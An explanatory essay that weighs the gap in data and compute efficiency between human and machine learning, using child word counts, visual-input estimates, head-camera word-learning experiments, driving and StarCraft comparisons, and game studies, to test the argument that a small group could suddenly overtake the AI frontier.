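# The data and compute efficiency gap between human learning and deep learning, and whether a small group could suddenly reach the frontier of AI

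## The argument and the terms it depends on

A twelve-year-old has heard roughly a hundred million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Deep learning sets those numbers by repeatedly feeding the network examples and adjusting it to reduce its error. Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, says the gap in training data looks enormous, then tries to explain most of it away. Other writers take the gap at face value. They reason that if children become competent on so much less material, the brain must use a better way of learning, and somebody will eventually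 find it.

Some people also argue that a handful of people with ordinary hardware could overtake the largest AI laboratories before anyone outside the group understood what they had. Reaching that conclusion from the fact that a child learns language from a hundred million words requires several separate claims, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

### Two kinds of efficiency

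Data efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given performance. Much of the literature calls this sample efficiency, and Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, offers it as one definition of intelligence. Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given performance. Researchers count training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly defines software progress as a fall in the training computation needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. A laboratory can therefore become more compute efficient by cleaning up its training text, without changing its learning algorithm.

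A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Take two imaginary learners that sort photographs. The Skimmer looks at each photograph once, at a cost of one unit of computation. The Ponderer replays each photograph, varies it and tests itself on the variations, at a cost of 1,000 units. Suppose the error rate after n photographs is 100/√n for the Skimmer and 10/√n for the Ponderer. Three points on their learning curves look like this:

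| Error rate | Skimmer: photographs | Skimmer: computation | Ponderer: photographs | Ponderer: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62,500 | 62,500 | 625 | 625,000 |
| 20% | 250,000 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 2,500,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

The Ponderer needs a hundredth as many photographs as the Skimmer to reach any given error rate, but ten times as much computation. Which of them is the better learner depends on whether photographs or chips are scarce. For most of the history of language models, text was plentiful and chips were expensive, so, as Knoche points out, developers usually did better by adding new text than by having models learn more from each page.

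The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that weighs every computer program that could have produced its data and favors the short ones. A commenter on Knoche's essay observed that it needs infinite computation but little data, unless the thing to learn is enormously complex. A learner can therefore be very data-efficient and still need a great deal of compute. A new method can also improve both data and compute efficiency, and Knoche accepts that some do. A small group that hoped to match human learning on cheap hardware would need a method that improves both by a very large amount.

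Any figure for data efficiency also depends on the learner's prior, which is what it assumes about a task before it sees any data from that task. These assumptions can come from evolution, a designer or earlier learning. Knoche objects that many comparisons leave out the prior, even though the same network can seem very slow to learn if it starts from random weights and quick if it has already been trained broadly.

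### Training, energy and limits

Training sets a model's parameters, and inference is running the model with those parameters. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody asks a question, so the two costs can be very different. Patel stresses that a company can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still profit, because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Knoche thinks that a human-level system might one day run on a consumer graphics card (a GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs) even if its training had needed far more computing power. The claims that matter most for a small group are about training. The distinction is hard to apply to people, because a brain learns while it works and nobody can divide its lifetime of computation into training and inference.

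We can infer very little about the brain's FLOP from its power use of about 20 watts, though people often cite that figure to show how little computation learning takes. Watts measure energy per second, so converting them to operations requires knowing how much energy each operation uses, and a synapse and a transistor do physically different things. Two machines can perform the same number of operations while one draws a thousand times as much power as the other. *How Does the Human Brain Compare to Deep Learning on Sample Efficiency?*, a LessWrong post, adds that energy was a much tighter constraint on biology than it is on engineers, who can buy more of it, and concludes that the brain's low energy use is weak evidence about what advanced AI will look like. The post treats data efficiency as more informative, since it may be part of what general intelligence is.

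The capability frontier is what the best existing AI systems can do at a given date. It is different from the efficiency limit, which is the least data or computation any possible learner would need to reach a given performance. That limit cannot be higher than what humans need to reach the same performance. A large gap between today's methods and the limit means there is room for improvement, but it does not show who will make the improvement or in how many steps.

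The most capable systems do not necessarily use the most efficient methods. A comment on the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* cites Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 as models whose developers are widely thought to have used large amounts of computation to make up for poor algorithmic efficiency. A small team could therefore have the most efficient method and still be well behind the capability frontier because it lacked chips.

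### Six premises

With these terms the argument comes apart into six premises.

1. People learn from far less data than current models.
2. Human learning takes less computation than frontier training runs, the largest runs of the leading laboratories.
3. These gaps come mainly from the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm could close them.
4. A small group with modest computing could find that algorithm and use it.
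5. Once the method worked at all, it would pass the capability frontier within months.
6. Outsiders would not notice in time to respond.

Premises 1 and 2 can be checked by measurement, though the measurements are hard. Premise 3 is a causal explanation of the results. Premise 4 and those after it are forecasts about a method that nobody has yet seen, and the evidence for them has to come from something other than comparing children with language models.

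### Who holds what

Steven Byrnes (2025), a safety researcher who studies the dangers of AI that would learn as the brain does, defends nearly the whole chain of argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. Takeoff is the passage from AI of little consequence to AI that outperforms people in almost every field, and "foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff. Byrnes expects that language models will never reach that level but that a different kind of algorithm will.

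His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. He argues that the design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and that humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. He concludes that there must be a "simple(ish) core of intelligence," which current AI lacks. A person can take up industrial design without a research program to adapt their brain to it, and he expects the same of a future AI.

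He then puts numbers on the later premises. He guesses that a single gaming GPU would be enough for training, so tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system once the method was known. He estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. By superintelligence he means a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. Two years is longer than the "months" of premise 5, but superintelligence is also far beyond today's capability frontier.

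His version of premise 6 involves little secrecy. He expects the decisive work to come from researchers who play with toy models and publish the results openly on arXiv and GitHub. Outsiders could read all of it and see no reason to care, because the systems would do nothing impressive until very late. He admits that much of this is guesswork. He doesn't defend the GPU estimate in that post, and he thinks such AI is "probably 5–25 years" away.

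Replying to Knoche, Byrnes wrote that data efficiency is not his main reason for expecting training to take little compute. He bases premise 2 mostly on guesses about what computations the brain performs. Evidence that the data gap is much smaller than it looks would therefore weaken the popular version of the argument but leave most of Byrnes's version unaffected.

Patel addresses premise 1. He considers the usual explanations for the gap (evolution, the child's eyes and ears, the size of the brain) and finds them all too small to account for it. He grants that bigger networks need less data, but says the published scaling laws (fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as parameters, data or computation grow) limit that reduction. He concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether," which brings him close to premise 3. He doesn't argue for premise 2, or that a small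 group could reach the frontier. He says AI has improved mainly because laboratories bought more and better data, with hundreds of experts writing examples for each skill. According to him, those laboratories now plan to automate AI research first and then give the data problem to the automated researchers, which would take a great deal of money.

Knoche denies premise 3. He thinks the shocking ratios come from comparing a person who has evolved instincts and years of experience with a network that starts from nothing, or a child who sees and touches with a model that gets only text. He also attributes some of the gap to size, since by his rough count the brain has many times more connections than the largest models have parameters. He attributes the rest to several missing parts. An important one is the world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action, which lets a system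 plan and practice on imagined experience. His central claim is that most of these parts would improve data efficiency by using more computation. They would make AI more like the Ponderer, which is poorly suited to a gaming GPU. He doubts that anyone could train a human-level system with less than about a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer GPU.

It is less clear how much this weakens Byrnes's argument. Knoche says that the rest of the argument depends on claims about neuroscience that his own essay does not examine, and in a reply to Byrnes he allowed that he might lack imagination about what other algorithms are possible. Byrnes thinks the picture of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent but wrong, partly because brains learn continually and partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

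Yarrow Bouchard infers from the same gap that human-level AI is far off. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard argues that scaling up existing models will not solve six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. In Bouchard's view, artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires solving all six, and language models have made no progress on any of them, so AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. Bouchard declines to guess whether it will take 30 years or 120, because nobody understands the basic science involved.

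This inference looks weak in two ways. The claim of no progress is too strong, at least for data efficiency. Knoche notes that after its long initial training, a leading language model will often pick up a novel notation from one example. The premise is also in tension with the conclusion, because if progress in basic science is as hard to predict as Bouchard thinks, an early breakthrough is hard to rule out. The near-term forecast depends on the assumption that the six problems are separate and must be solved one by one, whereas Byrnes thinks a single discovery would settle most of what is missing. Byrnes told Knoche that his own view and Bouchard's sounded "very compatible," and they do agree that current methods lack something fundamental, but they disagree about how much would follow from one success.

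### When people learn cheaply and nothing sudden follows

A commenter on Byrnes's post complained that it mixes the claim that AI is nowhere near the limits of data or compute efficiency with the far more contentious claim that a small group that few people are tracking will suddenly reach the frontier. The commenter found some justification for the first claim but only Byrnes's intuition for the second. The complaint is fair as a matter of logic, because people could learn from less data and with less computation than frontier models (premises 1 and 2) even if premises 4 to 6 were all false.

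In one such world, the better method exists but a small group cannot find it. The final training run may be cheap, but finding the method may take thousands of failed runs. The method may also be a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage grows with the size of the training run. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements in language model training were of this type. A team with one graphics card could test such a method, see almost no benefit and drop it. Premise 2 does little to solve this problem, because a run far smaller than a frontier run can still be far beyond a small team's budget. Byrnes also concedes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without success.

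Premise 5 can fail even after a small group succeeds. A machine with exactly a child's data efficiency, raised on a child's data, would know what a child knows, while the systems at the capability frontier have learned from a large share of everything people have written. Byrnes replies that such a machine could study whatever it lacked, very fast. He may be right, but the machine would first have to be good at studying, and early versions of most things work badly. Another commenter hoped that brain-like systems would learn badly before they learned well, and that seeing a machine improve itself would alarm people while there was still time to act. In that case premise 6 would fail as well.

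A method can also spread quickly without changing which developers lead. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for the outcomes of its own attempts. A commenter on Knoche's essay recalled that one form of it, in which a program checks the model's answers in mathematics or code, became a central part of training for every frontier model during 2025, and cited this as a precedent for how fast a new idea could reach the frontier. It is a good precedent for speed, but the systems that gained were already at the frontier, and their developers had the chips to use the idea as soon as they saw that it worked.

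## How much data people and models learn from

Premise 1, that people learn from far less data than current models, depends partly on how data is counted. Counting is fairly easy for language, because both people and models take in words. It becomes hard when sight, touch and years of ordinary life also count as data, and estimates of the gap can then range from a factor of a million to no gap.

### Words

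Researchers measure the speech around a child by having the child wear a small recorder all day and using software to estimate how many words adults spoke nearby. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports an average of 17,267 adult words a day for 84 two-year-olds, with a range from about 4,000 to 34,000. That is 6.3 million words a year for the average child, and between 1.5 and 12.6 million at the extremes. Knoche cites recordings of children between 2 and 48 months old that also suggest a few million words a year. At the average rate in the 84 homes, the total by age 13 would be about 80 million words. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on small, fixed amounts of text, is based on a similar round figure of 100 million.

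*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough upper and lower bounds on how many words people hear and read by age 20. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, takes a million words a month as a soft upper limit on the speech a child hears, which gives 60 million words by age 5 and roughly 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week for most of their youth might reach 400 million. Children in homes with little talk may hear 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age 5 and about 30 million by age 20 if they never read. Frank points out that a child who has heard this little can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

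The models' side of the count has moved quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, on 500 billion tokens, and the largest corpus Frank could cite in 2023 was a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion. Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but the developers of open models often disclose it. Knoche lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing three of these corpora by four estimates of human input gives the following ratios:

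| Person | Words heard or read | GPT-3 (500 billion tokens) | Llama 3.1 (15 trillion) | Llama 4 Scout (40 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, little speech, no reading | 30 million | 17,000 | 500,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Age 13, BabyLM's figure | 100 million | 5,000 | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| Adult, Patel's figure | 200 million | 2,500 | 75,000 | 200,000 |
| Age 20, avid reader | 400 million | 1,250 | 37,500 | 100,000 |

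Counting both people's and models' data in words would lower every ratio by perhaps a quarter, which hardly matters when the ratios are this large. In 2023 Frank put the gap between language models and children at four or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and at no less than three for the most literate adults. With the newer corpora, the middle of the range is about five orders of magnitude.

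Patel gives a higher estimate, "close to a million fold." He assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to the 200 million in the table. Forty trillion tokens is 200,000 times that number, and a million-fold difference would require 200 trillion. Patel believes that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so he may be right about some unpublished ones, but none of the disclosed figures is close to 200 trillion. His hourly rate is also somewhat high for small children, since the average in the 84 homes was about 1,400 words an hour over a twelve-hour waking day.

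Popular versions of the comparison depend just as much on the choice of corpus. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. GPT-3's 500 billion tokens spread over 92,000 years come to 5.4 million a year, which is about what a small child hears. At that rate, 40 trillion tokens would take more than seven million years.

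The ratios in the table describe how much each learner consumed, and the amount each would have needed for the same result could be quite different. Developers in 2025 had more text and more chips than in 2020, and they used both to make models that knew more. Their learning methods were surely not 80 times worse. A person who has taken in 200 million words also performs differently from a model that has taken in 40 trillion tokens. The person lacks most of what is in the larger corpus, and the model makes mistakes that the person wouldn't.

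A fairer test compares how well people and models perform after learning from the same amount of data. When Frank wrote, people did far better. Language models trained on human-sized amounts of text produced, in his judgment, incoherent autocompletion at best, and couldn't pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Adults also pass most of the tests that researchers set for large models, after learning from a tiny fraction of the language. Frank is still cautious about the comparison, because psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of support, while models usually get complicated ones in text alone.

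### Sight and the other senses

A child also sees, hears, touches and moves, and most words reach a child along with something to look at. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, used this in a 2024 talk at Harvard to argue that a small child has received more data than a language model. Knoche sets out LeCun's calculation and then corrects it. LeCun multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibers by 10 bytes a second for each and by 16,000 waking hours in the first four years, which gives about 1.15 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That is about 57 times the 20 terabytes in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each. By age 12, the ratio grows to about 170.

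Knoche's largest correction lowers the rate for each fiber from LeCun's 10 bytes (80 bits) a second to 10 bits. The lower rate comes from a 2006 study in which Koch and colleagues recorded guinea pig retinal cells responding to natural scenes. They estimated that a human retina, with about a million output cells, sends roughly 10 million bits a second. Knoche also counts the second eye as adding only 20% more information, since the two eyes see nearly the same scene, which brings the total to 12 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake by age 12, the eyes deliver about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes.

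For the text, he replaces LeCun's corpus with one of 40 trillion tokens and measures its information content instead of its size on disk. A token takes about 16 bits to store, but much of any text is predictable from what came before, so he estimates that each token carries only about 4 bits of new information, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits for the whole corpus. By this measure, the child's eyes have received about 15 times as much information as the text contains. If the text is counted at its stored size, the factor falls to 4.

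The estimate of 15 may well overstate the child's data relative to the text. It removes nearly all the predictability from the text, but removes from the visual stream only what the retina itself filters out. A toddler looks at the same kitchen for hundreds of hours, and little of what they see later is new. Knoche mentions this long-term repetition but doesn't try to subtract it. Estimates that start from different units vary widely. Patel guesses that the senses supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, a 40-trillion-token corpus is 400 times as large. A commenter on Knoche's essay used a published rate of a billion bits a second for all the senses together to calculate an upper bound of about 4 × 10¹⁷ bits over a somewhat longer youth, or 2,500 times the text corpus. Patel's and the commenter's figures differ by a factor of about a million,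 almost entirely because of different views of how much in a sensory stream is worth counting.

The count for models is also incomplete, because many frontier models train on pictures and video. Byrnes argues that anyone who counts a sighted person's visual input should count the models' visual training data too. He doesn't know how many bytes that would be but expects it to be a lot.

### Blind and deafblind people

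Byrnes and Patel both argue that the visual stream doesn't explain why people need so few words, because people without it don't need many more words or end up less capable. People born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are as intelligent as anyone else except on tasks that directly require the missing sense. Byrnes estimates from memory that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%, though he says that how to calculate these shares is controversial.

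The argument is a good one against adding up raw bits. By Byrnes's breakdown, a deafblind person receives at most 0.5% of the usual sensory data. Half a percent of Knoche's total is about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits, a thirteenth of the information in the text corpus. Deafblind people have general intelligence without nearly all of the usual data, so most of it can't be necessary for general intelligence, and it probably doesn't explain much of why sighted people learn quickly.

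Deafblind people learn from more than language. They handle things, move through rooms, feel the results of what they do, and have other people who respond to them. A text-only model gets none of this. Touch might teach the same facts about objects and causes that sight does, but from fewer bits. Knoche's allowance for the other senses is much bigger than Byrnes's. He thinks hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where the limbs are might double the total, in which case a blind child would still take in more than a text corpus. Even by Byrnes's shares, the shortfall of 13 times is far smaller than the 200,000-fold gap in word count. The case of deafblind people rules out the idea that people are clever because of how much they see, but it leaves open how much they owe to a modest amount of the right kind of physical experience.

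Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. This argument is weaker, because he gives no count of signed language, and a deaf child in a signing household may see a lot of it. Neither he nor Byrnes cites a study that compares how much experience blind or deafblind children need to reach a given level of ability.

### What a network learns from a child's own recordings

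Training a network on the same footage that a child saw avoids having to choose a unit. The best-known attempt uses SAYCam, about 500 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours from one of these children, whom Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* calls Sam. If a toddler is awake for 4,000 hours a year, the 61 hours are about 1% of Sam's waking time over the recording period.

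The network had two halves. One turned a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other did the same for words spoken near the child. Training pulled the two lists closer together when the frame and the words came from the same moment and pushed them apart when they didn't. If people often say "ball" with a ball in view, the numbers for the word come to resemble the numbers for the object. The researchers built in no knowledge of grammar or word meaning, and the visual half had trained only on Sam's footage.

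To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from Sam's videos and had it choose the frame that fitted best. Vong and Lake (2025) report in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* that it was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a vast number of captioned web images, got 66.7% on the same test. The network came within about five points of CLIP after training on 61 hours of one toddler's recordings, partly because the test limits how high any model can score. Categories such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous in a cluttered frame, and CLIP did badly on them too.

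The network learned much less than Sam did. It did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room." Lake told Scientific American that its pattern of easy and hard words doesn't match children's. The test covered only nouns for visible things, and Eva Portelance, a computational linguist at the Mila institute in Quebec, noted that children also pick up verbs, sentence structure and abstract ideas early. Vong and Lake call the network's performance "modest" on 64 further categories, which used pictures that didn't come from Sam's videos.

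More footage helped less than one might expect. Vong and Lake used speech-recognition software to transcribe all 500 hours, which gave them seven times as many utterances as the hand-made transcripts. With automatic transcripts of the original videos, accuracy on the 22 categories was 56.9%. A network trained only on other videos of Sam did about as well, at 57.1%, so the first network hadn't just memorized scenes that reappeared in the test. Combining the two sets raised accuracy to 63.2%. They then trained a separate network for each of the three children and tested it on 41 categories. The best results were 51%, 49% and 43%, so the method works for more than one child, but not very well. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) built in an assumption by biasing a network toward picking out whole objects before attaching words to them. It scored 2.6 points higher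 than the original on a test of Sam's footage.

The largest experiment of this kind, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), separated learning to see from learning words, using 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Some networks received a vision component already trained on 1.7 billion internet images, while others received one trained only on the children's videos. Accuracy on 60 common objects reached 81.6% with internet-trained vision but was far lower, though above chance, with vision trained on the children's videos, however much footage was used in the word-learning stage. Because the photographs in the main test might have favored internet-trained vision, the researchers also tested the networks on frames showing the children's own surroundings, and the result was the same.

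By an automated rating, only about a tenth of the utterances referred to something visible in the frame. Training the best network on just that tenth raised its accuracy to 88.8%, while training it on everything else cut accuracy sharply. A network can therefore learn the names of common objects from a few hundred hours of well-matched speech and video if it can already see well. Most of the data went into learning to see. At one frame a second, the researchers' sampling rate, a child awake for 4,000 hours a year would need almost 120 years to see 1.7 billion images. Children learn to see in a year or two, in a few rooms, perhaps with help from what evolution built into the visual system.

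One-year-olds recognize few of the test words, although they have already had more hours of experience than the networks got. In their second year, children improve on a much steeper curve than any of the networks. Frank and colleagues speculate that memory, attention and social understanding mature during that year and speed up word learning. On a harder vocabulary test, for children aged 5 to 12, their best network reached only 48%, partly because many of the words never occurred in its training data, and the children's curve was again steeper. The network learns more from the first few thousand hours, at least when it starts with good vision, but the child learns far more from the hours that follow, so no fixed factor describes the difference between them.

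### Driving and StarCraft

Outside language, the usual example is driving. Patel says that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Knoche gives about 200 million autonomous miles for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and 10 billion miles for Tesla's customers using its supervised self-driving system. If the teenager averages 30 miles an hour, 20 hours of practice covers 600 miles. Waymo's total is about 330,000 times that distance, and Tesla's is about 17 million times.

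Counting only the lessons leaves out what the teenager already knows about roads, objects and other people, though how much that earlier experience contributes is a separate question. Patel says that even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life leaves a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude. Sixteen years contain roughly 90,000 waking hours. Tesla's 10 billion miles take about 330 million hours to drive, or about 3,700 times as long, which fits Patel's range. Waymo's 200 million miles take under 7 million hours, only about 75 times as long as the teenager's waking life. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would bring its ratio closer to Patel's range if simulated experience counts as data.

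Total mileage is a poor measure of how much driving data a self-driving system needs. It grows with every car on the road, but a company may not have learned from every mile and might have been able to stop collecting data earlier. These companies are also aiming for a driver much safer than a teenager with 20 hours of practice.

Network size is another confound. Bigger networks need less data, but the network that steers a car has to run on the car's own computer. Knoche calculates that the computer in current Teslas, with 16 gigabytes of memory, has room for at most 32 billion parameters, even if each takes only 4 bits. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses. If one synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, which is very uncertain, the teenager's network is more than 4,000 times as large. Knoche suspects that this difference in size is the main reason self-driving systems seem to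 need so much data, and that reliable self-driving may have to wait for better onboard hardware.

Byrnes doubts that size is the explanation. He says that no general learning algorithm that exists today would become a human-level driver after 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books followed by 30 hours of driving. If one could, he argues, somebody would have done it already, since it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. Knoche answered that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing algorithm could probably learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, and put the chance at 60%. It would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Nobody has run either experiment. Even Knoche's hypothetical system would need far more driving experience than a teenager's 30 hours, unless the teenager's whole life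 counts as practice.

StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, offers cleaner numbers because every second of play takes place inside a computer. AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. DeepMind's paper doesn't give the total length of these games, so Knoche worked it out from the training details. Twelve training setups, each taking in about 25,000 new steps a second, ran for 44 days, and one step covered on average 0.369 seconds of game time:

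12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,300 years.

A person can become competitive in well under a year of play. The ratio of AlphaStar's play to a person's is therefore above 13,300 for the whole project, and above 1,100 for each of the twelve setups. But people also bring a lifetime of other experience to the game, and AlphaStar's developers had no particular reason to limit the number of games, since extra games took only computing time.

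For the same reason, it is debatable whether self-play counts as data. A developer concerned about scarce data could say that AlphaStar used only the 971,000 human games and generated the rest itself. Byrnes rejects this way of counting for comparing machines with people. He argues that a person mostly isn't taking in the world while replaying a chess game in their head, so imagined practice uses up part of a human lifetime instead of adding to it. On his view, the comparison should include the 13,300 years whether or not a simulator produced them.

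### The range for each comparison

| Comparison | Model's data divided by a person's | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Language, corpora of 15 to 40 trillion tokens | 37,500 to 1.3 million | The models also end up with far more knowledge |
| Text corpus against vision to age 12, in bits | 1/15 to 1/4 | Nobody has subtracted the repetition in what a child sees |
| Text corpus against a deafblind person's senses, in bits | 13 or more | Byrnes's shares are from memory |
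| Naming objects from head-camera video | No single ratio | The best networks borrowed vision from 1.7 billion images |
| Driving, lessons only | 330,000 to 17 million | Leaves out 16 years of life |
| Driving, whole life included | 75 to 3,700 | Small onboard networks, and mileage that may exceed what training needed |
| StarCraft II | Above 1,100 to above 13,300 | Self-play is computation as much as data |

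Premise 1 is well supported for language. By any plausible count, a current corpus contains more than 10,000 times as many words as a person hears and reads, and people also did better in the few comparisons that held the amount of text equal. The popular figure of a million times is at the top of the range. Nobody has a trustworthy ratio for learning as a whole, and the figures for learning to drive fall by a factor of about 4,500 if the rest of the teenager's life counts as data.

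## What people know before they begin a task

A teenager's 20 hours of driving lessons are less impressive if the previous 16 years count as practice. People may learn new tasks quickly in general because they already know most of what the tasks require. If so, we can infer little from the data gap about how the brain learns, and Premise 3, that the gap comes mainly from the learning algorithm, loses much of its support. To test this, researchers have to change what a learner knows at the start while keeping the task the same. They have tried this by taking familiar cues away from people and by building knowledge into machines.

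### A game without familiar cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) begins with a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Players got no instructions. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the pictures and needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

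The main experiment used a larger game with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. The player had to fetch the key and then reach the door, and got no reward before that. The researchers made several versions with the same underlying structure and the same shortest solution, and recruited a separate group of 120 people online for each one. These are the averages:

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
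|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with platform-like textures | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
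| All of these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 | About 9 times the original |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players did even worse when the game hid which things were objects, because they no longer knew which places were worth visiting. In the hardest version they wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. If the 20-minute average covers only those who finished, it probably understates the difficulty.

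The agent couldn't solve the larger game, so Dubey and colleagues tested it on versions of the smaller one. Masking the objects' meaning, the objects themselves or the cues to where a character can walk made no significant difference to its performance. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of inputs it needed. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which treats a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears. The agent therefore had one useful assumption built in, although it supposedly started from nothing.

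Masking the cues slowed people by a factor of 11, which is much smaller than the gap between people and the agent. On the small game, the agent used about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did. If full masking slowed people 11-fold on that game too, they would need about 33,000 inputs, and the agent would still need about 120 times as many.

Players of the hardest version still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. Turning the game on its side and reversing the arrow keys each raised the average time to about 3 minutes. The researchers struggled to finish a version they built that combined the visual masking with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The remaining factor of 120 could come from these other priors or from a better way of learning, and some of it surely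 comes from the weakness of a 2018 agent.

### Building the knowledge in

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), a program that starts with some of the knowledge people bring to a game. EMPA assumes that a game contains objects of several kinds, that contact between two kinds has a definite result, such as pushing or destroying, and that certain conditions win or lose the game. It receives a list of the objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see.

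EMPA considers possible descriptions of the game's rules and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

p(rules | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | rules) × p(rules)

A description gains probability when it predicts what EMPA has observed. EMPA runs the most probable description as a simulator to search for a winning plan. If it hasn't yet seen what happens when two kinds of object touch, it plans a way to bring them together, even when that takes many steps.

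With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. Picking one takes only about 125 bits if all are equally likely, whereas an ordinary game-playing network has to find workable values for more than a million parameters. EMPA needs little data largely because its built-in assumptions rule out nearly all possibilities before play begins.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 fairly simple games. They measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step. On this measure, a player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores about 1,600 times as high as one who wins two of them in 250,000 steps. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games and beat people on roughly two-thirds. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program, was more than 100 times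 less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

When a commenter on Knoche's essay cited this result, Byrnes objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning system and so provides no evidence about a gap between people and deep learning. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that known algorithms can match people when given good priors, and that people are less impressive without their usual priors. In this commenter's view, both findings suggest that the human learning algorithm isn't special.

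Byrnes is right about the limits of the comparison, because EMPA differs from Double DQN in its algorithm as well as its prior. EMPA searches through possible rules instead of adjusting a network. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its purposeful exploration with mostly random moves, it still had its notions of objects and goals but failed badly in games that require a long chain of steps before any reward. In those games, built-in knowledge wasn't enough without a good way of using it. Still, EMPA is decent evidence that learning simple games as fast as people do requires no unknown learning rule. It's doubtful that this extends to language or driving, since nobody has written down the equivalent assumptions for either.

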